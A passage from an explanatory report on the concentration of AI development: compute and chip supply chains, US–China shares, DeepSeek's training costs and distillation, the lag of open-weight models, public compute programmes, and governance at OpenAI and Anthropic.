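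log 2 / log (4/3) ≈ 2.4 years

Epoch AI rounds this to two and a half years. Starting from 20%, the two companies would have 27% after one year, 36% after two and 47% after three.

This is an illustration rather than a forecast, and it relies on very few years of data. It looks plausible for 2026 because outside analysts expected each company to reach 5 or 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. Growth may slow after that. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its power capacity will have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2025, compared with a factor of 3 a year before. Better chips would still make its computing capacity grow faster than its power use.

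### Chips come from even fewer companies

Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stanford HAI. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest with chips they design themselves, and AMD and Huawei have smaller shares. Google has shown that a company with enough money and engineers can reduce its dependence on Nvidia.

Nvidia and AMD design their chips but have no factories of their own. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost every leading AI chip, so a developer that switches from Nvidia to AMD still depends on TSMC. TSMC in turn relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. AI chips also need a special kind of fast memory, whose leading suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

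Concentration among suppliers has different effects from concentration among developers. TSMC makes chips for competing customers, so its position does not by itself give one developer an advantage over another. But an earthquake, a blockade or a war in Taiwan could hold back nearly all developers at once. TSMC began production at an expanded site in the United States in 2025, but most of the risk remains. The small number of suppliers is also one reason governments use chips to regulate AI.

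### The United States and China

The five developers in the table above and the five hyperscalers are all American. The United States also has most of the chips. According to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records and domestic production, 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives similar shares for the AI supercomputers in its dataset.

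By contrast, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a Chinese government research institute, estimated that China had 39% of the world's "intelligent computing capacity" and the United States 31%, according to *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025).

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | 53% | 32% |
| AI computing capacity sold since 2022, by location | 72% | about 10% |
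| Performance of known AI supercomputers, March 2025 | about 75% | about 15% |
| "Intelligent computing capacity" (Chinese estimate) | 31% | 39% |

The Chinese institute may use a broader definition that includes older or weaker chips. For frontier AI, the estimates based on sales and customs records are more relevant, and hidden imports are too small to reverse their conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, most likely about 660,000. Even the highest figure is about 8% of the 20 million sold worldwide.

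Smuggling helps explain why estimates of China's share vary. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. Adding 660,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips raises it to about 8%. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, so they can use more than they own, and more than are located in China.

China's share of notable models is about three times its share of chips. One reason is that a model can be notable without being large. Another is that many chips in the United States serve users in other countries or do work unrelated to new models. Both countries' model counts are also slightly inflated, because Stanford HAI credits a model to every country where at least one of its authors works.

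The gap in computing capacity between the United States and China may grow. In 2024 the United States had 67% of the power capacity of the AI data centres identified in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026). If companies build everything they have announced, the US share will reach 73% in 2030 and China's will be about 5%. But some of those sites may never open, and the projection leaves out any that Chinese companies have not announced.

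China is unlikely to make up the difference with its own chips soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, largely because it can't get enough fast memory.

### How close are the leading systems?

Several developers have systems of similar ability. On the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 94.3%, xAI's Grok 4 scored 92.7% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 91.3%, according to Stanford HAI. This is fairly weak evidence, because the test is too easy to distinguish between systems that score above 90%.

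Arena, a public ranking, avoids that problem by showing people two answers to the same question and asking which they prefer. *US vs China*, an anonymous website that credits its numbers to Stanford and Arena, says that the best American model was 2.7 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese one in early 2026, compared with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 points in early 2023. The small gap suggests that the models answer everyday questions about equally well, but people's preferences may reveal little about performance on long or difficult tasks.

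More computing capacity does not guarantee a better model either. Google DeepMind probably had more than Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet in May 2026 Epoch AI judged it behind both Anthropic and OpenAI at autonomous programming tasks. Open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

The leading companies therefore face real competition from each other, and none has a secure lead. Similar test scores are good evidence against a monopoly but much weaker evidence against an oligopoly, because the same few companies can compete fiercely for years without a new one joining them.

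### Developers publish less

Claims about concentration are becoming harder to check because developers reveal less about their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, training dataset size or training time for several of their largest models. Stanford HAI reports that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 came without their training code, and only four had training code that anybody could freely use. In 2020, about as many models had open training code as had unreleased code.

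The most common form of release in 2025 was access through an API, which developers used for 45 of the 95 models. An API lets programmers send requests to a model on the developer's computers. They can test its answers but can't inspect its parameters. Open-weight release without restrictions was the second most common form.

Secrecy can also distort the trends. The largest published parameter counts have stayed near a trillion for three years, more likely because the developers of the largest models stopped publishing the number than because models stopped growing. Secrecy also makes countries harder to compare. American models seem to use more training compute than Chinese ones, but American developers have not reported enough in recent years to confirm it.

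Companies have a reason to keep their methods secret, because explaining them helps competitors. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that companies also have reasons to publish, such as attracting researchers, impressing investors and getting outsiders to find faults in their work. They worry that secrecy and the cost of training will together leave few independent people able to examine the most influential models. They recommend both public computing resources for safety research and outside audits of company systems.

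## Can developers with less money catch up?

A model of any given ability gets cheaper to train every year, so a small developer can eventually build what only the richest can build now. Meanwhile, the richest can use the same savings to build something better. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls these the access effect and the performance effect. For example, training a network to classify 93% of ImageNet images correctly cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. By then, the leading developers had moved on to models like GPT-3.

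### How the gap can grow while costs fall

Suppose better chips and methods together cut the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability to a third each year. The leading developer spends $100 million on training this year and triples its budget every year. A smaller developer spends $10 million every year. The last two columns show how much effective computing each budget buys, counting the leader's first training run as 1.

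| Year | Cost of matching the leader's first model | Leader's budget | Leader's effective computing | Smaller developer's effective computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | $33 million | $300 million | 9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | $11 million | $900 million | 81 | 0.9 |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $2.7 billion | 729 | 2.7 |

Shortly after year 2, the smaller developer can match the leader's first model. By then the leader has about 90 times as much effective computing as the smaller developer, up from 10 times at the start. If the leader was already growing at this rate before the start, the smaller developer goes from one year behind to two years behind by year 2. It would stay one year behind if it could also triple its budget each year.

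How much it matters to have the best system depends on the task. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one is worth almost nothing, and small developers can catch up completely. But in share trading, a firm with a slightly faster or better system can take most of the profit.

Unlike the two developers in the example, real developers don't all know the same methods, and they can use models they didn't train. Pilz and colleagues point out that leaders keep some methods secret, which widens the gap, while open-weight models give everyone else abilities they could not afford to create.

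### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model that it described as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 each. About 96% of the hours went into next-token prediction on 14.8 trillion tokens, and most of the rest went into training the model to handle longer texts.

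The number is consistent with the model's size and data, though some people doubted it. The short formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the chips could perform in the reported time at a normal rate. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours.

According to the technical report, the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes staff, and it is a poor guide to the hardware a company needs before it can start. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At $30,000 per chip, including servers and network, the cluster would have cost about $61 million, eleven times the reported cost of training. DeepSeek also had access to other chips. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created DeepSeek, had reportedly bought about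 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100s by 2021.

If V3 took the same share of DeepSeek's research computing as final runs did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, DeepSeek would have spent $25 million to $58 million on research computing in total. The real total was probably higher, because V3 was not the company's only model that year. Even so, it was probably a small fraction of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024.

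### How DeepSeek saved computing

The largest saving came from dividing most of the network into experts, as in Beam. For each token, V3 scores its experts and uses the eight with the highest scores, along with the parts that process every token. This uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, so training took about an eighteenth of the computing that using all of them would have needed.

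This design works badly if a few experts get most of the tokens, because the chips that hold the others sit idle. DeepSeek's training program therefore added a small number to each expert's score when choosing which to use. After every training step, it lowered the number for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones.

DeepSeek also did most of the multiplication with numbers stored in 8 bits instead of the usual 16, which in theory doubles the speed. Rounding errors can build up with 8-bit numbers, so DeepSeek kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit numbers.

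The third saving came from working around the H800's slow connections. Tokens have to travel between chips to reach their experts, and the chips would otherwise have spent about as long exchanging data as calculating. DeepSeek's engineers arranged the work so that chips could send the data for one batch while calculating with another.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse and took 30.84 million hours on H100s, 11 times as many chip-hours as V3. Llama also used 11 times as many parameters for each token, and the two models learned from similar amounts of text, so V3's mixture-of-experts design alone can account for most of the difference.

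V3 was closer to the existing trend than investors thought when technology shares fell in January 2025. According to Epoch AI's estimates, it used about a sixth of the compute of GPT-4, which had come out 21 months earlier, and scored somewhat higher. That is roughly the reduction to expect over 21 months if the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of nearly 3 each year.

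CTV News reports that R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek released in January 2025, cost $294,000 to train on 512 H800 chips. That figure covers only the extra training, because R1 started from V3, an earlier DeepSeek model. A developer without a strong model to start from would have to pay to train one as well.

DeepSeek shows that a company with far fewer chips than the leaders can get close to them. It is weaker evidence that developers with little money can do the same, because its chief executive said that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China.

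### How distillation works

A developer can also save money by learning from a stronger model. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher:

1. The developer collects prompts, such as mathematics problems and requests for programs.
2. The teacher answers them, ideally writing out its reasoning.
3. The developer removes bad answers. A program can check the mathematics and run the code.
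4. The student trains on the remaining answers by predicting each next token, as it would with any other text.

If the developer can see the teacher's probabilities as well as its words, the student can learn more from each token. Suppose a text reads "She poured a cup of", and the teacher gives "tea" a probability of 0.5, "coffee" 0.4 and "water" 0.1. An ordinary training example contains only one of these words. In distillation, the loss can include all three:

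loss = −(0.5 × ln p(tea) + 0.4 × ln p(coffee) + 0.1 × ln p(water))

Here p is the student's probability for each word. If the student gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss is 1.05. The loss is lowest, at 0.94, when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Customers who use a model over the internet usually get only the words, without the probabilities, but the words can be enough to train a student. A million answers of 5,000 tokens each, at $10 per million tokens, would cost $50,000.

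DeepSeek compared two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 47% of the problems from one year's AIME competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, it solved 73%. Copying a strong model's reasoning worked much better than having the small model discover its own. The method suits developers who follow others, because somebody has to pay for the strong model first.

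### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI?

News reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI's researchers believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from building competing models this way. When DeepSeek's researchers submitted their R1 paper to the journal Nature, they told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

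OpenAI showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning, so nobody could simply collect the full text. This gives DeepSeek's denial some support. But the denial is narrower than the accusation, because it does not rule out training on ordinary ChatGPT answers. V3 probably learned from some of those, since people post them all over the web. Outsiders can't settle the question because DeepSeek has not published its training data. Its chip-hour figure is plausible, but that doesn't settle the question either, because distillation could improve a model without changing the computing needed for its main training run.

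The dispute has since widened to other Chinese developers. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at cyberattacks, and The Decoder suggested that distillation might be the reason. A distilled model learns best the skills that appear in the outputs it is trained on, and American developers try to stop their models from producing attacks. This explanation is plausible, but a weak result on one kind of task is poor evidence of how a developer trained its model.

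### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best open-weight models were on average three months behind the frontier between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months behind between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI measured the lag for each day by finding the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. To allow for noise, it compared the models on many random samples of the benchmark results and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it won in at least 5% of the samples.

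That test is lenient, because a model that is probably worse can still pass. If the open-weight model must score higher, the lag in 2026 is six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be even larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. And the leading companies don't release all their best models, so some of the strongest have no score. But private tests can also exaggerate the gap, because the people who run them often use open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured copy can score lower than the original.

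How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones varies by task. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, open-weight models took over a year to match GPT-4. R1 appeared only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, but did not fully catch up.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute measured how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models at cyberattacks. The best open-weight model in its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* was GLM-5.2 from Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost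 seven months older.

The gap of four to seven months is smaller than the six to ten months AISI measured for most of 2025. However, two closed models made unusually large advances in April 2026, and the institute warns that it can't predict from its results how soon open-weight models will catch up. In October, Epoch AI put the gap on cyber tasks at six to seven months. With so few measurements, it is unclear whether the gap is shrinking.

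A lag in months also doesn't measure how much better the best models are. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combination of benchmarks. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that this matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By then, however, the best closed model scored 60.

For many users, a model that is half a year old is good enough if it costs less. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. The difference was much larger between Claude Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $0.28. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. But they judge that newer models such as Kimi K3 can do many of the programming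 tasks behind Anthropic's revenue.

### Why is the lag so short?

Meta and Alibaba have released some of the best-known open-weight models, and both have enormous revenues. But Z.ai, another open-weight developer, had a research computing budget only about 4% of OpenAI's. In the earlier example, a developer whose budget was 4% of the leader's but grew just as fast would be about a year and a half behind, but Z.ai's models were only four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

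Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI released in January 2026, is another example. Epoch AI gives it about the same score as Grok 4, which is half a year older, but estimates that Kimi took less than a fiftieth of the compute. At the usual rate, half a year of progress in methods would explain less than a factor of two of that difference. The compute estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and Kimi's score may overstate its ability, but errors alone probably don't explain such a large difference.

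Followers can skip many failed experiments because they know which methods worked. They can read the papers and download the models that others publish, and some can distil stronger systems. These advantages would not take them past the leader, and they would help less if the leaders stopped publishing and found ways to prevent distillation.

Small developers can also choose their training data more carefully. Stanford's *AI Index Report* gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the non-profit research institute Ai2. It has about a twentieth as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3 but rivals much larger models on some benchmarks. Ai2 also publishes its training data and code, so other developers can repeat the work and improve on it.

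### Can public computing programmes close the gap?

Governments have tried to give researchers and small companies access to chips they can't afford. The British government paid for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. The European Union supports a network of "AI factories", centres that offer start-ups and researchers time on public supercomputers. One of the largest of these machines, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 chips. Each chip in Isambard-AI and JUPITER is roughly as fast as an H100, so we can estimate how long two well-known training runs would take if nobody else used the machines.

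| Site | Chips | DeepSeek-V3's run | Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 3 weeks | 10 years |
| JUPITER | about 24,000 | 5 days | 2 years |
| Data centre Anthropic rents from xAI | equal to 300,000 | 9 hours | 9 weeks |

Public machines are therefore large enough to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 but not a frontier system. But hundreds of projects share them, and few get a whole machine for weeks. The EU also plans "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. One could repeat Grok 4's training run in about six months, but by the time they open, frontier runs will probably be several times larger.

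In 2024 the United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers time on government supercomputers and access to computing and models donated by companies. The task force that designed the programme had asked for $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. That is less than a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, and the pilot has been much smaller than proposed.

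In 2022, when frontier models were cheaper to train, researchers used a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM, which had 176 billion parameters and was about as large as GPT-3. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, coordinated the project, and more than a thousand researchers took part. Training took about three and a half months on 384 chips. BLOOM covered 46 human languages and was free to download, but it came two years after GPT-3 and generally did worse on English tests. It was also trained on only about two tokens per parameter, which DeepMind showed that same year was far too few.

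Developers seem to need more than chips to catch up. The Swiss model Apertus took about twice as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3 but is less capable. Its developers used all 70 billion parameters for every token, and they left out web pages whose owners had objected to AI training. A public project may reasonably accept such limits, and Apertus gives researchers a large model they can inspect completely. But a government that wants a frontier system would also need to compete with companies for engineers who know how to build one.

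### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Most small developers rely on models that others have trained, and Hugging Face is the main place to find them. In September, Huang (2026) announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. The site has more than 3 million models and 18 million users.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder and that users would not need Nvidia chips. Nvidia has good reason to support open-weight models, because people need chips to run them. But critics quoted in The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) pointed out that it could still make models on the site run fastest on its own hardware. Rival chipmakers, which use the site to test and distribute their products, may be less willing to depend on it once Nvidia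 owns it.

The US Department of Justice has asked how the purchase of Hugging Face would affect Nvidia's competitors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face*. Nvidia would gain power over which models are easy to find and which chips run them well, but not control of the models themselves. Anyone who has downloaded a model can keep running it and, if the licence allows, publish it elsewhere.

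The companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports that Huang resigned in November 2026. His successor will therefore be responsible for keeping his promises.

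## Who controls the companies that build frontier systems?

At each leading American developer, a few people or one small body can choose most of the board, and outside investors can't outvote them. But a board needs money and chips to carry out its decisions, so the investors and cloud companies that supply them also have power. The developer decides who may use its models. OpenAI's history shows how much power the right to appoint a board gives when someone else supplies the money.

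### OpenAI's board and Microsoft's money

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with Elon Musk among its founders and early donors. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its board did not answer to investors. But OpenAI also could not raise money by selling shares, and donations could not pay for ever larger training runs.

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit has always controlled this subsidiary. Investors' profits were capped, at 100 times their investment for the earliest investors. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and became OpenAI's only cloud supplier. By October 2024 it had invested $13.75 billion, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission. The nonprofit kept its formal authority, but the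 company depended on one investor for both money and computing.

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Four of the six directors, including Ilya Sutskever of the AlexNet team, made the decision. Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Within days it offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Sutskever, who had changed his mind. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

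The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and no court or shareholder vote overruled it. It reversed the decision because OpenAI could not have continued without its staff. Microsoft made their threat to leave credible, since it could employ them all and give them chips to work with. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The episode is therefore better evidence of the employees' power than of Microsoft's, although they would have had less power without a rich company to go to. The board did not concede everything, since Altman did not regain his seat on it until March 2024 and Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him, remained a director.

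Microsoft then received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

In October 2025 OpenAI removed the limits on profits and turned the subsidiary into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the interests of shareholders, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue them for failing to do so. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares. Employees, former employees and other investors held 47%, and Microsoft held roughly 27%. Microsoft (2025) said that its stake would have been 32.5% if new investors had not bought shares in OpenAI's recent funding rounds.

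The Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI Group but appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. It also has a safety and security committee that can halt the release of a model. But when the new structure took effect, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the board they were supposed to oversee. OpenAI said one of the seven would leave the company's board within a year.

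The Foundation also has a financial interest in growth. Its shares were worth about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion. It will receive more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) presents this wealth as a way to pay for the Foundation's mission. The shareholding also means that holding back a profitable model would cost the Foundation money.

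Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032 but lost its exclusive cloud rights. OpenAI could now choose other suppliers, but it also promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Converge Digest.

OpenAI may next sell shares to the public. It filed confidential paperwork for this in June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Its president, Greg Brockman, has since said he thinks it will be ready in 2027 (Sostav, *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*, a Russian article based on Reuters). Musk had sued to remove Altman and undo the change to a for-profit business, but a judge dismissed the case in May after a jury found that he had sued too late. The dismissal removed an obstacle to the share sale but didn't settle whether the change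 was proper.

OpenAI's nonprofit kept its power over the board in both the 2019 and 2025 restructurings, and investors got better terms each time. A public listing would not by itself end the nonprofit's right to appoint directors, but it would add many shareholders who want a return.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's founders, who had worked at OpenAI, set up a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to try to protect the company's mission. It has places for five trustees, who are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust could at first elect one of the company's five directors, and was later to elect two and then three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

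Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, sets out five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
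| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| F | A company formed by seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The Class F share gives the founders far more votes than their financial stake would. According to Financial Express, each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, worth slightly over $20 billion at the offer price of $83. The seven founders vote among themselves on how to use the Class F share, so any four can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. At the valuation of $1.5 trillion that Reuters expected in October, four founders would together own only about 5% of the company.

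The trust can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly. It would have to persuade the directors it has elected to do so, or replace them with others who would. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay that predates the prospectus, doubts that this power would hold up in a real conflict. It cites OpenAI as a case where formal power differed from actual power, and notes that Anthropic's shareholders could apparently overrule the trust or change its rules.

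The prospectus partly supports that doubt. Mowshowitz reads it as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust can restrain the founders only while enough employees support it. That is less protection than a board majority suggests, but it prevents Amazon, Google or public investors from removing the trust on their own. Mowshowitz also expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, though he sees it as a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

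Once most of the founders have left, the Class F share will disappear and the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Companies have often used this arrangement to resist hostile takeovers, because a buyer can't replace the whole board in one election. For now, Anthropic uses an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominations and governance committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report. She is Dario Amodei's sister and one of the seven founders, so the founders help to run the structure that is meant to restrain them.

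Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, but the FTC reported in 2025 that both held non-voting shares. Google's 14% stake was worth roughly $135 billion in June 2026 (Nolan, 2026), and Amazon has committed up to $33 billion, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Some of their money depends on conditions. In April Google promised up to $40 billion more. It paid $10 billion at once and made the other $30 billion depend on milestones. Such conditions can give an investor influence without votes if the company needs the next payment.

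The listing made that less of a concern. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and a private sale to business partners. Google paid about $10 billion of this, which halved the conditional financing Anthropic could still request from Google, leaving $10 billion.

### Founders with extra votes

Special shares for founders are common in technology companies. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's share structure with those used by two owners of other frontier developers.

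Zuckerberg, who founded Meta, holds shares with ten votes each, while ordinary shares have one. If one person owns all the ten-vote shares, and these make up a fraction f of the company, that person's share of the votes is

10f / (10f + (1 − f))

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, a founder with 13% of the shares, roughly Mark Zuckerberg's stake in Meta, has 60% of the votes. This is close to Zuckerberg's actual voting power. A founder needs only slightly more than 9% of the shares for a majority. Meta's directors could vote to dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could then replace them. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, through the same kind of shares.

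Google DeepMind has no independent board. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one.

Musk's xAI has belonged to his rocket company, SpaceX, since February 2026. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June at $135 each, and within days its market value reached $2.64 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). Musk has long held most of SpaceX's shareholder votes, so he could raise money from the public without giving up control.

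In China, DeepSeek had no outside investors when it released V3 and R1. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, controlled it and had funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, so he was unusually free to publish models without charging for them. Alibaba is a listed company, but the Alibaba Partnership, a group of its senior managers, has the right to nominate most of the board. Shareholders can reject a nominee, but the Partnership can then appoint someone else until the next annual meeting. As with Anthropic's trust, a shareholder can own a large part of the company without choosing who runs it.

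### Investors who also supply the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing capacity they use, so their suppliers could do them more harm than most shareholders could.

| Developer | Who can choose most of the board | Main owners of the chips it uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Amazon, Google |
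| Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Alphabet |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Meta |
| xAI | Elon Musk | SpaceX |

The suppliers in the table come mostly from Epoch AI, which also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are interested in owning more chips themselves.

The FTC's staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, using confidential documents from all five companies. The staff found that the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. If a cloud company invested $4 billion and the developer had to spend $3 billion of it on that company's cloud services, which cost $1.5 billion to provide, the cloud company would earn back $1.5 billion. It would then have risked $2.5 billion for $4 billion of shares.

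These agreements can also make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers. Some contracts gave the investor exclusive rights or required the developer to treat it as well as any other cloud partner. Software written for one company's chips may also need a lot of work before it runs well on another's. The investors received confidential information about their partners' models, finances and customers, although all three build competing AI systems. At least one investor had a right to be consulted by its partner.

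The staff did not assess whether any of this was illegal, and their evidence from the companies ended in September 2024. Lina Khan, then head of the FTC, warned that such partnerships could "create lock-in". Since then, both developers have found more suppliers. OpenAI signed agreements with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. Anthropic added CoreWeave in April 2026 and then made its agreement with xAI, which covers the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2.

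Anthropic is paying up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its computing in 2025. If the money paid for Colossus 1 alone, each H100-equivalent would cost about $5.70 an hour, nearly three times the $2 in the earlier examples. The true hourly price is lower because the agreement covers more chips, but Epoch AI still suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium. According to The State of AI, the payments reportedly continue through 2029.

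The rental shows that a developer with enough revenue can get chips even from a rival. But it also gives Musk's company some power over Anthropic. Colossus 1 has about a quarter as much computing capacity as Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Losing it would be a serious problem, but Anthropic would probably survive because it has several other suppliers and has added capacity since then.

Investors therefore have only limited control over these companies. Microsoft could not prevent Altman's dismissal and later lost its exclusive rights, while Amazon and Google cannot vote on who leads Anthropic. Cloud companies also compete to supply the leading developers, so OpenAI and Anthropic can get better terms. A smaller developer with one backer and little revenue has much less choice.

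The stronger argument is that the need for money limits what any board can decide. OpenAI changed its structure twice to make investment easier. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus includes $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. If Anthropic's directors delayed a model for safety reasons, the company would lose revenue but still owe its suppliers. Some suppliers have several kinds of influence. Broadcom provides Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to lend it money to help pay for computing, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November.

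### Who may use a model?

Unless a model is open-weight, its developer can refuse to serve a customer. In August 2026, OpenAI did this to Cursor, a programming tool that offers models from several developers.

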